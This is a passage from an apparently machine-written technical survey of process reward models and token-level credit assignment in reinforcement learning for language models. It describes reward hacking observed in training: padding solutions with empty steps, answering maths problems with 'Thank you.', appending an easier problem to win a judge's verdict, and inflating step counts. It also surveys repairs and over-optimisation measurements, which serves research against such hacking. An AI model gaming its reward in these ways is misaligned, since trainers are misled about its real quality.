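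Gao and colleagues confirmed this by padding a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. They added nonsense such as "Step done." at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. When the PRM scores were summed, solutions with the first two kinds of padding scored far higher than the original. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did not correct this. With enough repeats of the last sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original both under the penalty and when the rewards were divided by the number of steps.

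### Clip and Delta

One of the two repairs that Gao and colleagues propose, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything above zero:

$$\tilde r_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.5. Padding can no longer raise the total reward, and padding that scores below the threshold lowers it.

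The other repair, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, they earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which total 0.9. This total always equals the first step's score because the scores of the steps in between cancel, as potentials do in a shaping reward.

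Adding steps after the first therefore doesn't change the total. Delta is still not a return-preserving split of the answer check, because the total also includes the first step's score, which the model can influence. But that score is at most 1, so a correct answer always outweighs it.

The return from step $k$ onward is $r_k$ plus the points for the answer, so training still favours steps with high scores. This happens only because the usual return leaves out the rewards of earlier steps, including the one from which Delta subtracted $r_k$. Counting those rewards, as whole-text credit does, would remove both the bias and nearly all of Delta's effect.

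The omission also leaves a small opening for padding. Suppose the model has a correct answer ready. Writing it as the final step has a return of 5, while writing an empty step that scores 0.9 and then the answer has a return of 5.9 at the same point. Earlier steps gain nothing from the delay, so the incentive is much weaker than with a plain sum. It didn't visibly harm the results on MATH, which are in percent:

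| Reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer check and whole-solution prediction | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Answer check and summed step scores, first pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Answer check and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer check, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

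The repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then contributed little. When models always chose the most probable token, Clip and Delta together beat the answer check alone by 0.2 to 0.9 points on five of the six models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and lost by 0.4 points on the sixth.

### Paying for the worst step

People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training. Its method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the lowest score, and gives later steps a return of zero.

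Take a solution with a sensible plan, a wrong calculation and a conclusion based on it:

| | Plan | Calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Return with the sum | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Without a baseline, summing step rewards makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, so a model can learn to plan and never calculate. If each planning step earns 0.8 points, ten of them would earn 8 under the sum but only 0.8 under the minimum, the same as a single step.

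To get the minimum out of ordinary reinforcement learning code, PURE reweights the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

Low scores get nearly all the weight. In the example, the calculation gets 98% of it, so its reward is −0.49 and the other two steps' rewards are almost zero. The rewards add up to approximately the lowest score.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. It was slightly better than earlier PRMs at finding the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

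With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 updates, but at about update 270 the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking.

Combining the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best results, averaging 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for answer checks on all the problems. These figures are for the best saved version of each model, so they leave out the later hacking. Much of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The combined method also led by 2 to 4 points on two other base models. The PRM had a clearer advantage in speed, since training with it matched the accuracy of answer checks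 in about 30% as many updates.

### From endless plans to "Thank you"

Cheng and colleagues sort the hacks they saw into three kinds. Summing the step rewards encourages the first kind, in which the model plans without solving the problem. One response to a trigonometry problem has seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use, but it never calculates a number.

In the second exploit, the model wrote the entire solution as one step. This happened with a baseline that subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. Suppose two solutions each have step rewards that total 0.5, and the average step in the other responses earns 0.1. A solution with two steps scores 0.3 after the subtraction, and one with ten steps scores −0.5. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines. A baseline that didn't depend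 on the number of steps solved the problem.

The third kind eventually appeared whenever the PRM was the only reward. The model answered maths questions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a good solution could still follow it. The PRM processes text from left to right, so the high score it gives these words doesn't reflect the fact that the response ends there. Since there are no later steps that could score low, the minimum step score stays high.

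Scoring a response by its lowest step reward encourages this hack more than summing the step rewards does. An extra step can never raise the lowest score but can reduce it, so the safest response has as few steps as possible. On problems with answer checks, a model gains nothing by giving an empty response, which probably explains why checking a tenth of the problems was enough to help.

Checking answers did not prevent one training collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in the combined method, some solutions became long and repetitive but still reached the right answer, so the checker marked them correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the model began to repeat itself in different words, and the program that measured repetition could not detect this.

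### Splitting, merging and adding steps

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a better option might be a generative PRM, a language model that reads the whole solution and writes a judgement of each step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, built one without using correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was right. The best version of the resulting PRM wrote out its reasons before judging a step. The team used this PRM with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

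At first the reward was just the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the solution. The model learned to attempt the problem and then add a different one it could solve. One response got a question about the length of a walk wrong, then multiplied a matrix by a number. The PRM gave it the full reward of 1.0, apparently because it judged the second problem instead of the first. Within 50 to 100 updates, the training reward reached its maximum and accuracy on the test problems approached zero. A simpler reward model that gave a verdict without judging the steps was not exploited until about update 400.

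Judging each step therefore did not stop the model from exploiting the verdict, and the model did not need step rewards to do so. Rahman and colleagues fixed this with format rules that allowed a reward only if the response had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

They then tried adding the share of correct steps to the reward:

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

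Here the PRM marks $k$ of the $n$ steps as correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if not. Step inflation raises the share of correct steps, $k/n$, without improving the solution. If one of five steps is wrong, the share is 0.8, but splitting the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones raises it to 0.95. The model solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 at update 270, with separate steps for remarks such as "This simplifies to b + 7." Both solutions were correct, but this reward led to the lowest test accuracy of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared. The model padded its solutions even though the total could never exceed 1, so limiting the total is not enough to prevent padding.

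Step inflation was even more extreme with selective advantage, a reward that updates the model only on correct steps in accepted solutions and incorrect steps in rejected ones. As solutions grew longer, the PRM judged them less reliably and marked few steps as wrong, so selective advantage no longer separated good steps from bad ones.

Another reward had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step $1/K$ in a solution of $K$ steps, so a fully correct solution always earned 1 in total. But training then subtracted the average reward of all steps in the group from each step's reward. If correct solutions average five steps, the average step earns 0.2. After the subtraction, a one-step solution has a total of 0.8, while a ten-step solution has $10 \times (0.1 - 0.2) = -1$. The model began to put everything into a single step, as also happened with PURE's unsuitable baseline. Rahman and colleagues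 report both this collapse and the step inflation under selective advantage for versions without a penalty on the number of steps.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM only to find the first mistake in a solution that the answer check has marked wrong. In 3,000 such solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and these opening steps made up 34% of the steps on average. The paper's method, VPPO, gives every token in a correct solution a return of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and later tokens get zero. The method then subtracts the group's average. VPPO uses the PRM's scores only to check whether they fall below a threshold of 0.8.

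Step inflation appeared here too. Suppose a 100-token passage goes wrong in its last 20 tokens. If the model writes the passage as one step, all 100 tokens get a return of zero, but if it writes the same text as five steps, the first 80 get 0.5. Markers such as "Step 2" defined the steps, so the model could create more steps just by adding markers. The finer division locates the mistake more accurately, but it also encourages needlessly detailed solutions.

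To fix this, VPPO gives no extra reward to the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the question. Small steps just before the mistake then mostly fall outside the rewarded text, and the number of steps stayed much lower. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the step markers and that this length may not suit every task.

### What a rearrangement can earn

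A step reward is open to these hacks if the model can gain by changing the number, boundaries or order of its steps without improving the solution. A trainer can test for this before training by rearranging a fixed solution and calculating its reward again. Take one with PRM scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, where the last step contains a mistake. Suppose that an empty step scores 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Without any reward for the final answer, the totals are:

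| Rule | Original | Two empty steps in the middle | One empty step at the start | Last step left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Clip, threshold 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The sum and the average of the step rewards encourage padding, but the minimum and Clip do not. The average, the minimum and Clip all reward leaving out a step that might be wrong. Delta rewards a safe opening. An answer check penalizes leaving out a step that the answer needs, but it doesn't discourage harmless padding.

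A return-preserving split passes this test unless the reward model itself prefers the rearranged text.

The trainer also has to check the advantages the algorithm uses, not just the reward totals. When each step earned $1/K$, correct solutions had equal totals until the algorithm subtracted an average from every step. With VPPO, smaller steps leave the maximum reward for a wrong solution at 0.5 but increase the number of tokens that receive credit from it. Delta gives the model an incentive to delay the answer, which also doesn't show up in the total.

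### DeepSeek's verdict and later successes

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reason using only automatic checks of the answer and its format. DeepSeek left out learned reward models because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a failed early attempt with process reward models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, that their correctness was hard to judge, and that a process reward from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

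DeepSeek objected to learned reward models that score whole solutions as well as to PRMs, so its objection is not evidence that finer rewards are easier to hack. For general questions, the company did use reward models trained on preferences between whole responses, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on them could also lead to hacking.

Step rewards may also discourage self-correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek's model learned to notice and fix its own mistakes because no reward interfered with the intermediate steps. Under PURE's minimum, for example, a solution that corrects a step scored −0.5 still has a lowest score of −0.5, so the correction earns nothing. VPPO avoids this because it looks for mistakes only when the final answer is wrong.

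"Inevitably" now looks too strong. On eight benchmarks, VPPO averaged 35.4%, 38.0% and 44.8% with three models, while GRPO with answer checks alone averaged 33.7%, 36.6% and 42.9%. A simpler method that mixed the average PRM score with the answer check did worse than GRPO on all three models. With the format rules in place, models trained with Rahman and colleagues' PRM averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for answer checks. However, that reward was the single verdict on the whole solution. On the three benchmarks where they compared reward designs, selective advantage scored 44.0% and the single verdict 41.1%, so judging individual steps can still improve scores.

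An agent acts over many turns, and each step is an action such as clicking a button or running a program. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded separately for each step on a website may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Giving these rewards only when the whole task succeeds removes the incentive, but then an untrained agent that always fails learns nothing. The paper recommends rewarding efficiency only on success, and rewarding progress when a check of the website's state confirms it. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise advises against using PRM scores as the main reward.

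Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, instead reduce the process reward during training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, with one language model judging each turn and another judging most of the finished work. The method compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn and did not add the scores of later turns, so the agent could not accumulate a large return by taking more turns. Hacking still occurred. At first the process reward improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later the agent reasoned excessively and repeated tool calls, and its process reward kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and its work got worse. This may be because inspecting the footage again looks diligent to a judge of single turns, even when the agent should be finishing.

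In a second version, Zhao and colleagues kept the process reward at full weight for 20 updates and then reduced it to zero over the next ten. On the longest tasks, which took more than 60 turns on average, this version scored 0.293, compared with 0.239 for a constant weight and 0.201 for no process reward. On the shorter tasks, the process reward added little or nothing even when they phased it out. The result for the longest tasks comes from 26 test tasks, scored entirely by a model judge. A trainer also needs a measure of the finished work that the agent has not yet learned to exploit in order to know when to start reducing the weight.

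## What experiments show about exploitation under redistributed rewards

Models have produced padded solutions and empty answers to earn step rewards. This is weak evidence about redistribution, because redistribution keeps a response's total reward fixed. However, surveys tend to discuss finer-grained rewards as one group, and two surveys from 2026 disagree about whether such rewards help.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking partly to the way a reward model compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into one number, so that a sound proof and an invented one can get the same score. Their remedies include human marks on passages, step scores and token-level rewards. They conclude that dense supervision across a response gives the model fewer ways to exploit the reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026),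 in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, take the opposite view, that sparse rewards are harder to hack "because they offer fewer degrees of freedom". They argue that each extra shaping reward gives the model something new to exploit, but add that sparse rewards can teach a model to be right for the wrong reasons.

Neither argument applies well to a return-preserving split. The split adds no information about what people want, so the compression is as severe as before, and it doesn't increase the reward the best policy can get.

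Alternatively, better credit assignment may just optimise a flawed score faster. Wang and colleagues describe how stronger optimisation turns small errors in a proxy into systematic exploitation, but they don't apply this to token-level credit.

These views predict different results when a model trained with finer credit is compared with one trained without it at the same distance from the reference model. The model with finer credit should have higher true quality if finer credit closes loopholes, and lower true quality if it opens them. If finer credit only speeds up optimisation, the two models should have about the same quality, but the one with finer credit should reach that distance in fewer steps.

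### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard way to draw such curves. A gold model stands in for people and labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from those labels. The language model then trains on the proxy's scores, and the gold model scores its responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted both scores against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score approximately follows

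$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how quickly that rate falls. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. Beyond that point, choosing from more responses lowers the gold score. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets.

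Lambert describes a variant that needs fewer resources, which splits a preference dataset in half and trains a reward model on each half. One model supplies the training reward and the other tests the result, so over-optimisation appears as a growing gap between their scores. The two models may share mistakes, though, because the same people labelled both halves.

In 2024, Rafailov and others extended the gold-model approach to DPO and similar methods. According to Wang and colleagues, quality also fell in these experiments at large KL divergences, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete. A DPO-trained model assigns an implicit reward to every token, so token-level rewards do not in themselves prevent over-optimisation.

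*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the amount of hacking in best-of-n sampling depends on how far the proxy and the gold model disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested five existing methods using an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes, and most of the methods over-optimised. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the proxy on new preferences after each round of training, which narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores, but by less each time.

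*Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates what happens when the proxy is wrong about different kinds of response. If the errors concern the highest-scoring responses, the win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A method that optimises faster would reach larger divergences sooner, and a short training run might end before the problem appears.

A larger increase in the proxy score can also accompany a smaller increase in quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used each of three reward models to select the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The responses selected with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model had the highest proxy scores of the three sets but the lowest scores from the gold model.

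No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a redistributed reward with a terminal one using a gold model and matched KL divergence. The closest experiments test graded rewards, which change the score of the whole response but not how credit is divided among its tokens. In one coding environment, giving partial credit for each test passed, instead of all-or-nothing credit, made no significant difference to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gave responses half a point for each of two constraints they met. When one constraint was much easier to meet at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both. In other cases, the model needed partial credit to learn both.

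### Faster progress on the proxy

The experiments on redistribution itself mostly report the score that training maximised. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer users helpfully. They compared attention-based credit (ABC) with a terminal reward and with an equal share of the score for every token. Cao and colleagues ran the same comparison with Shapley-based credit (SCAR), reusing Chan and colleagues' code for reviews and dialogue but a 1-billion-parameter model for summaries:

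| Task | Terminal reward | Equal shares | Redistribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 (ABC) |
| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 (ABC) |
| Dialogue, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 (ABC) |
| Reviews, Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 (SCAR) |
| Summaries, Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 (SCAR) |
| Dialogue, Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 (SCAR) |

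Chan and colleagues' figures are averages over training, so they reflect learning speed as well as the final result. On film reviews, ABC matched the terminal reward's highest score in fewer than half as many steps, then exceeded it. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. Cao and colleagues' figures are for finished models on new prompts.

Chan and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. At almost every divergence, ABC had a higher reward than the model trained on the terminal reward, which drifted too far from the reference model and then moved partway back. Cao and colleagues found a similar advantage for SCAR on film reviews and took it as a sign that the improvements were genuine and did not come from gibberish.

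The reward on these plots is the proxy, so a higher curve doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The highest reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence depends only on the total scores, so this limit is the same for a terminal reward and a return-preserving split. A higher curve means that training came closer to the limit, with less of the KL divergence coming from changes that don't affect the score. That is an improvement if the score is accurate, but if the score overrates flattery, a model closer to the limit may flatter more at the same KL divergence. In the film-review task, a sentiment classifier provides the reward, so a review full of praise might score very well without being a good review.

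RED rewards each token with the change in the prefix score. Li and colleagues report that on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chat responses, RED reached a higher KL divergence from the reference model than ordinary PPO. Most of the extra divergence came early in training, and then the divergence levelled off. Their comparisons therefore match neither the KL divergence nor the proxy reward.

### Do judges prefer the results?

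Independent judges mostly preferred the results of redistribution, which suggests that it did more than lead models to exploit the score. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, AlpacaEval 2.0's language-model judge preferred the ABC model's answers to those of the terminal-reward model 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues report seeing no more over-optimisation with ABC than with the terminal reward, but say they had not explored the question fully.

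Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred summaries from models trained with SCAR to those from models trained with a terminal reward 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's dialogue answers 56.3% of the time. Against ABC, the figures were 60.3% for summaries and 54.9% for dialogue.

Li and colleagues also asked people to judge the responses. For each of three datasets, 20 participants answered 10 questions by choosing the best of three responses, and they could choose more than one. On Nectar, they chose RED's response 42.0% of the time and ordinary PPO's 23.5%. The figures were 46.5% and 36.5% on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries, and 56.0% and 26.5% on SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The samples are small, but these human choices are better evidence of real improvement than any of the reward scores.

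The size of the gains is less reassuring. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead in the reward score implies a particular win rate, which can be compared with the judge's. For RED, the judge is GPT-4, and the last column leaves out ties:

| Comparison with a terminal reward | Lead in average score | Win rate the lead implies | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.004 | 50% | 54% |
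| RED, TL;DR, LLaMA 3 | 0.10 | 53% | 53% |
| SCAR, dialogue | 0.38 | 59% | 56% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA 3 | 1.66 | 84% | 59% |
| RED, Nectar, LLaMA | 2.02 | 88% | 63% |
| SCAR, summaries | 2.75 | 94% | 61% |

Small leads in reward score correspond roughly to the judges' preferences, but large ones greatly overstate them. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. An inconsistent judge pulls every win rate towards 50%, and an average lead can include many pairs in which the other response scored higher. A reward model may also be overconfident before any training on its scores begins. The one used for the summaries in the last row agreed with human choices only about 74% of the time.

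Even if over-optimisation explains part of the gap, redistribution may not be the cause. A model trained for longer on the terminal reward might reach the same proxy score and get an equally poor rating from the judge.

### Where the reward and the judge disagree

Li and colleagues trained three base models, so their results allow a more detailed look. They asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model with a version that had only learned to imitate example answers. The table gives the average reward and the judge's margin, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

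| Setting | Reward, terminal | Reward, RED | Margin, terminal | Margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA, PPO | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Nectar, LLaMA, RLOO | −0.08 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Nectar, LLaMA 3, PPO | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5, PPO | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA, PPO | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA 3, PPO | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
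| TL;DR, Qwen2.5, PPO | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward rose in every row, while the margin rose substantially in four, barely moved in one and fell slightly in two. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons per model. Two margins can easily differ by 10 points by chance with that few comparisons, so the small falls are not evidence of harm. The two measures also diverged with LLaMA on TL;DR, where the margin more than doubled although the reward hardly changed.

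The Nectar results deserve more weight than those of a typical test with a model judge. GPT-4 ranked the responses in that dataset, so the reward model had learned to imitate GPT-4, which then judged the results. This is close to the gold-model set-up, though the KL divergence differed. By this test, the LLaMA run shows a large real gain, while the LLaMA 3 run shows an extra 1.66 points of reward with almost no change in the margin.

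With LLaMA 3, RED changed the answers even though the margin barely changed. Against the imitation-trained model, RED won 44.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5%, while ordinary PPO won 38.0% and lost 25.5%. When GPT-4 compared the RED and PPO models directly, it preferred RED by 41% to 29%. The extra reward therefore probably came with some improvement, but much less than its size suggests.

One of Li and colleagues' sample answers suggests how this could happen. When asked who the first king of Belgium was, the LLaMA 3 model trained with ordinary PPO denied that Belgium had a king of its own. The RED model correctly named Leopold I, but added a paragraph of detail that falsely claimed he led the Allied forces in the Hundred Days of 1815 and gave the wrong month for his death. Li and colleagues present this answer as a success, and it is better than the other one. But a reward model that gives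 higher scores to detailed answers, and can't check the details, would reward the false ones too. A single answer can't show that this happened, or that redistribution made the false details more likely.

A safety result looks more like reward hacking at first. On SafeRLHF, one reward model scores helpfulness and another, the cost model, scores harm. In the simpler of the two set-ups, the training reward is the helpfulness score minus the harm score, divided by two. When Li and colleagues added RED to RLOO in this set-up, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44.2% to 37.0%.

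However, the harm score rose by even more, from 0.85 to 2.05, so the combined score fell from 0.24 to 0.11 on the test prompts. The model therefore did not exploit the combined score it was supposed to maximise, though someone watching only the helpfulness score might have thought it did. In the four other comparisons on this dataset, all with PPO, the share of safe answers rose by 0.1 to 7.1 percentage points.

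### How much the gains depend on accurate credit

If token-level rewards reduce reward hacking by identifying which tokens deserve credit, they have to assign that credit accurately. Splitting the score equally among all tokens is a useful test of this explanation, because it adds no information about which tokens matter.

In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, splitting the reward equally across tokens produced 86% of ABC's gain over the terminal reward. On their film review task, the equal split did worse than the terminal reward. Cao and colleagues found that the equal split beat the terminal reward on reviews but did worse in dialogue. The studies may differ partly because one measured average reward during training and the other measured final reward. Even so, their results don't give a stable estimate of how much accurate credit contributes.

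Splitting the reward equally among tokens helped most clearly with long texts. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write reviews in four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews grew longer, training on the terminal reward became less stable and often lost a good policy after reaching it. Training remained stable with equal shares, ABC or attention weights from the language model itself. The terminal-reward runs that succeeded did about as well as those on shorter texts. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for settings that would prevent the failures.

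Splitting the reward equally among tokens may help because it gives the whole response a usable signal before PPO's critic has learned anything. When the critic still predicts zero everywhere and $\lambda$ is 0.95, almost none of a terminal reward reaches the opening of a 300-token response. With equal shares, each token receives its own share plus a shrinking fraction of the later ones, which adds up to about $20/300$, or 7% of the score, for every token except those near the end. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, ABC also greatly reduced the critic's prediction error.

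Equal shares can bias the length of responses, because each token's share depends on that length. Suppose "Yes, he was" scores 0.8, and adding 20 tokens of filler would leave the score unchanged. If the model stops after "was", the end-of-text token receives a quarter of the score, or 0.2. If it adds the filler, the remaining 21 of the 24 tokens receive 0.7 in total. Without a critic, training would therefore favour padding that does not raise the score, and if the score were negative, it would favour stopping early. This bias could not have made much difference in the film-review test, where the length was nearly fixed.

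RED still beat the terminal reward when Li and colleagues added noise to its token rewards. This is weak evidence that the accuracy of those rewards matters little, because even at the highest setting the noise varied only as much as the original rewards, which leaves a correlation of about 0.7 between the noisy rewards and the originals. The model was still learning from RED's token rewards, though less clearly. A test with only noise would show more about whether accuracy matters.

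Twenty people also judged whether RED's token rewards looked reasonable, and 97% of their answers were yes. They considered only the most important words and had no other way of dividing the reward to compare with. This result is hard to reconcile with Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models perform close to chance on half-finished responses, unless the few large token rewards are much more reliable than the rest.

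Li and colleagues also found a result that the theory does not predict. RED's total leaves out the prompt's score, which is constant for a given prompt. When they restored this score by spreading it equally over the tokens, the average test reward with LLaMA on Nectar fell from 3.48 to 2.77. Ordinary PPO scored 1.46, so about a third of RED's apparent gain depended on how they handled that constant. On the training prompts, the two versions scored almost the same, 3.35 and 3.34. The difference on the test prompts may be chance, or it may come from the same dependence on length that affects equal shares.

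Poor credit assignment can do harm. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Nectar, ABC did worse than the terminal reward with both base models. With LLaMA 3, its reward was 2.48 instead of 3.97, and it lost to the imitation-trained model by 24.5 points, whereas ordinary PPO won by 12.5. The proxy reward and the judge's ratings were both lower, so this was poor optimisation, not reward hacking. With LLaMA, the average score before training was negative, so ABC would have given the largest penalties to the words that drew the most attention. That cannot explain the LLaMA 3 result, because its scores started out positive.

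Token scores that don't preserve the total can also fail. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested scores from a model that had seen feedback on the solution. These scores ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 59% of the time, even though the solution had helped shape the feedback. All five training set-ups that used such scores did worse on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than GRPO with a reward for only the final answer. They produced complete answers more often than GRPO did, so format doesn't explain their worse results.

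More careful attribution can still improve performance when the underlying signal is good. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, accuracy on mathematics was 48.0% with a reward for the final answer alone. Adding each step's reward equally to all of its tokens improved accuracy, and dividing that reward among the tokens according to their estimated influence raised it further, to 53.8%. The experiment did not test for reward hacking.

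Whether finer credit speeds up optimisation also depends on how much computation it takes. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) scored each reasoning step by sampling ways to continue from it, which took 91% of all generated tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward outperformed ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but was 7.8 percentage points behind after the same training time and 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens. None of the four dense rewards in the study beat GRPO at equal training time.

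Redistribution can take much less compute, since ABC and RED use numbers that the reward model has already computed. SCAR's compute use falls in between. Cao and colleagues found that it earned less reward per GPU hour than ABC when it scored single tokens, but more than the other methods when it scored phrases. Comparing methods at equal numbers of updates can therefore make a compute-heavy method appear to over-optimise faster than the terminal reward, when the terminal reward would over-optimise sooner at equal compute.
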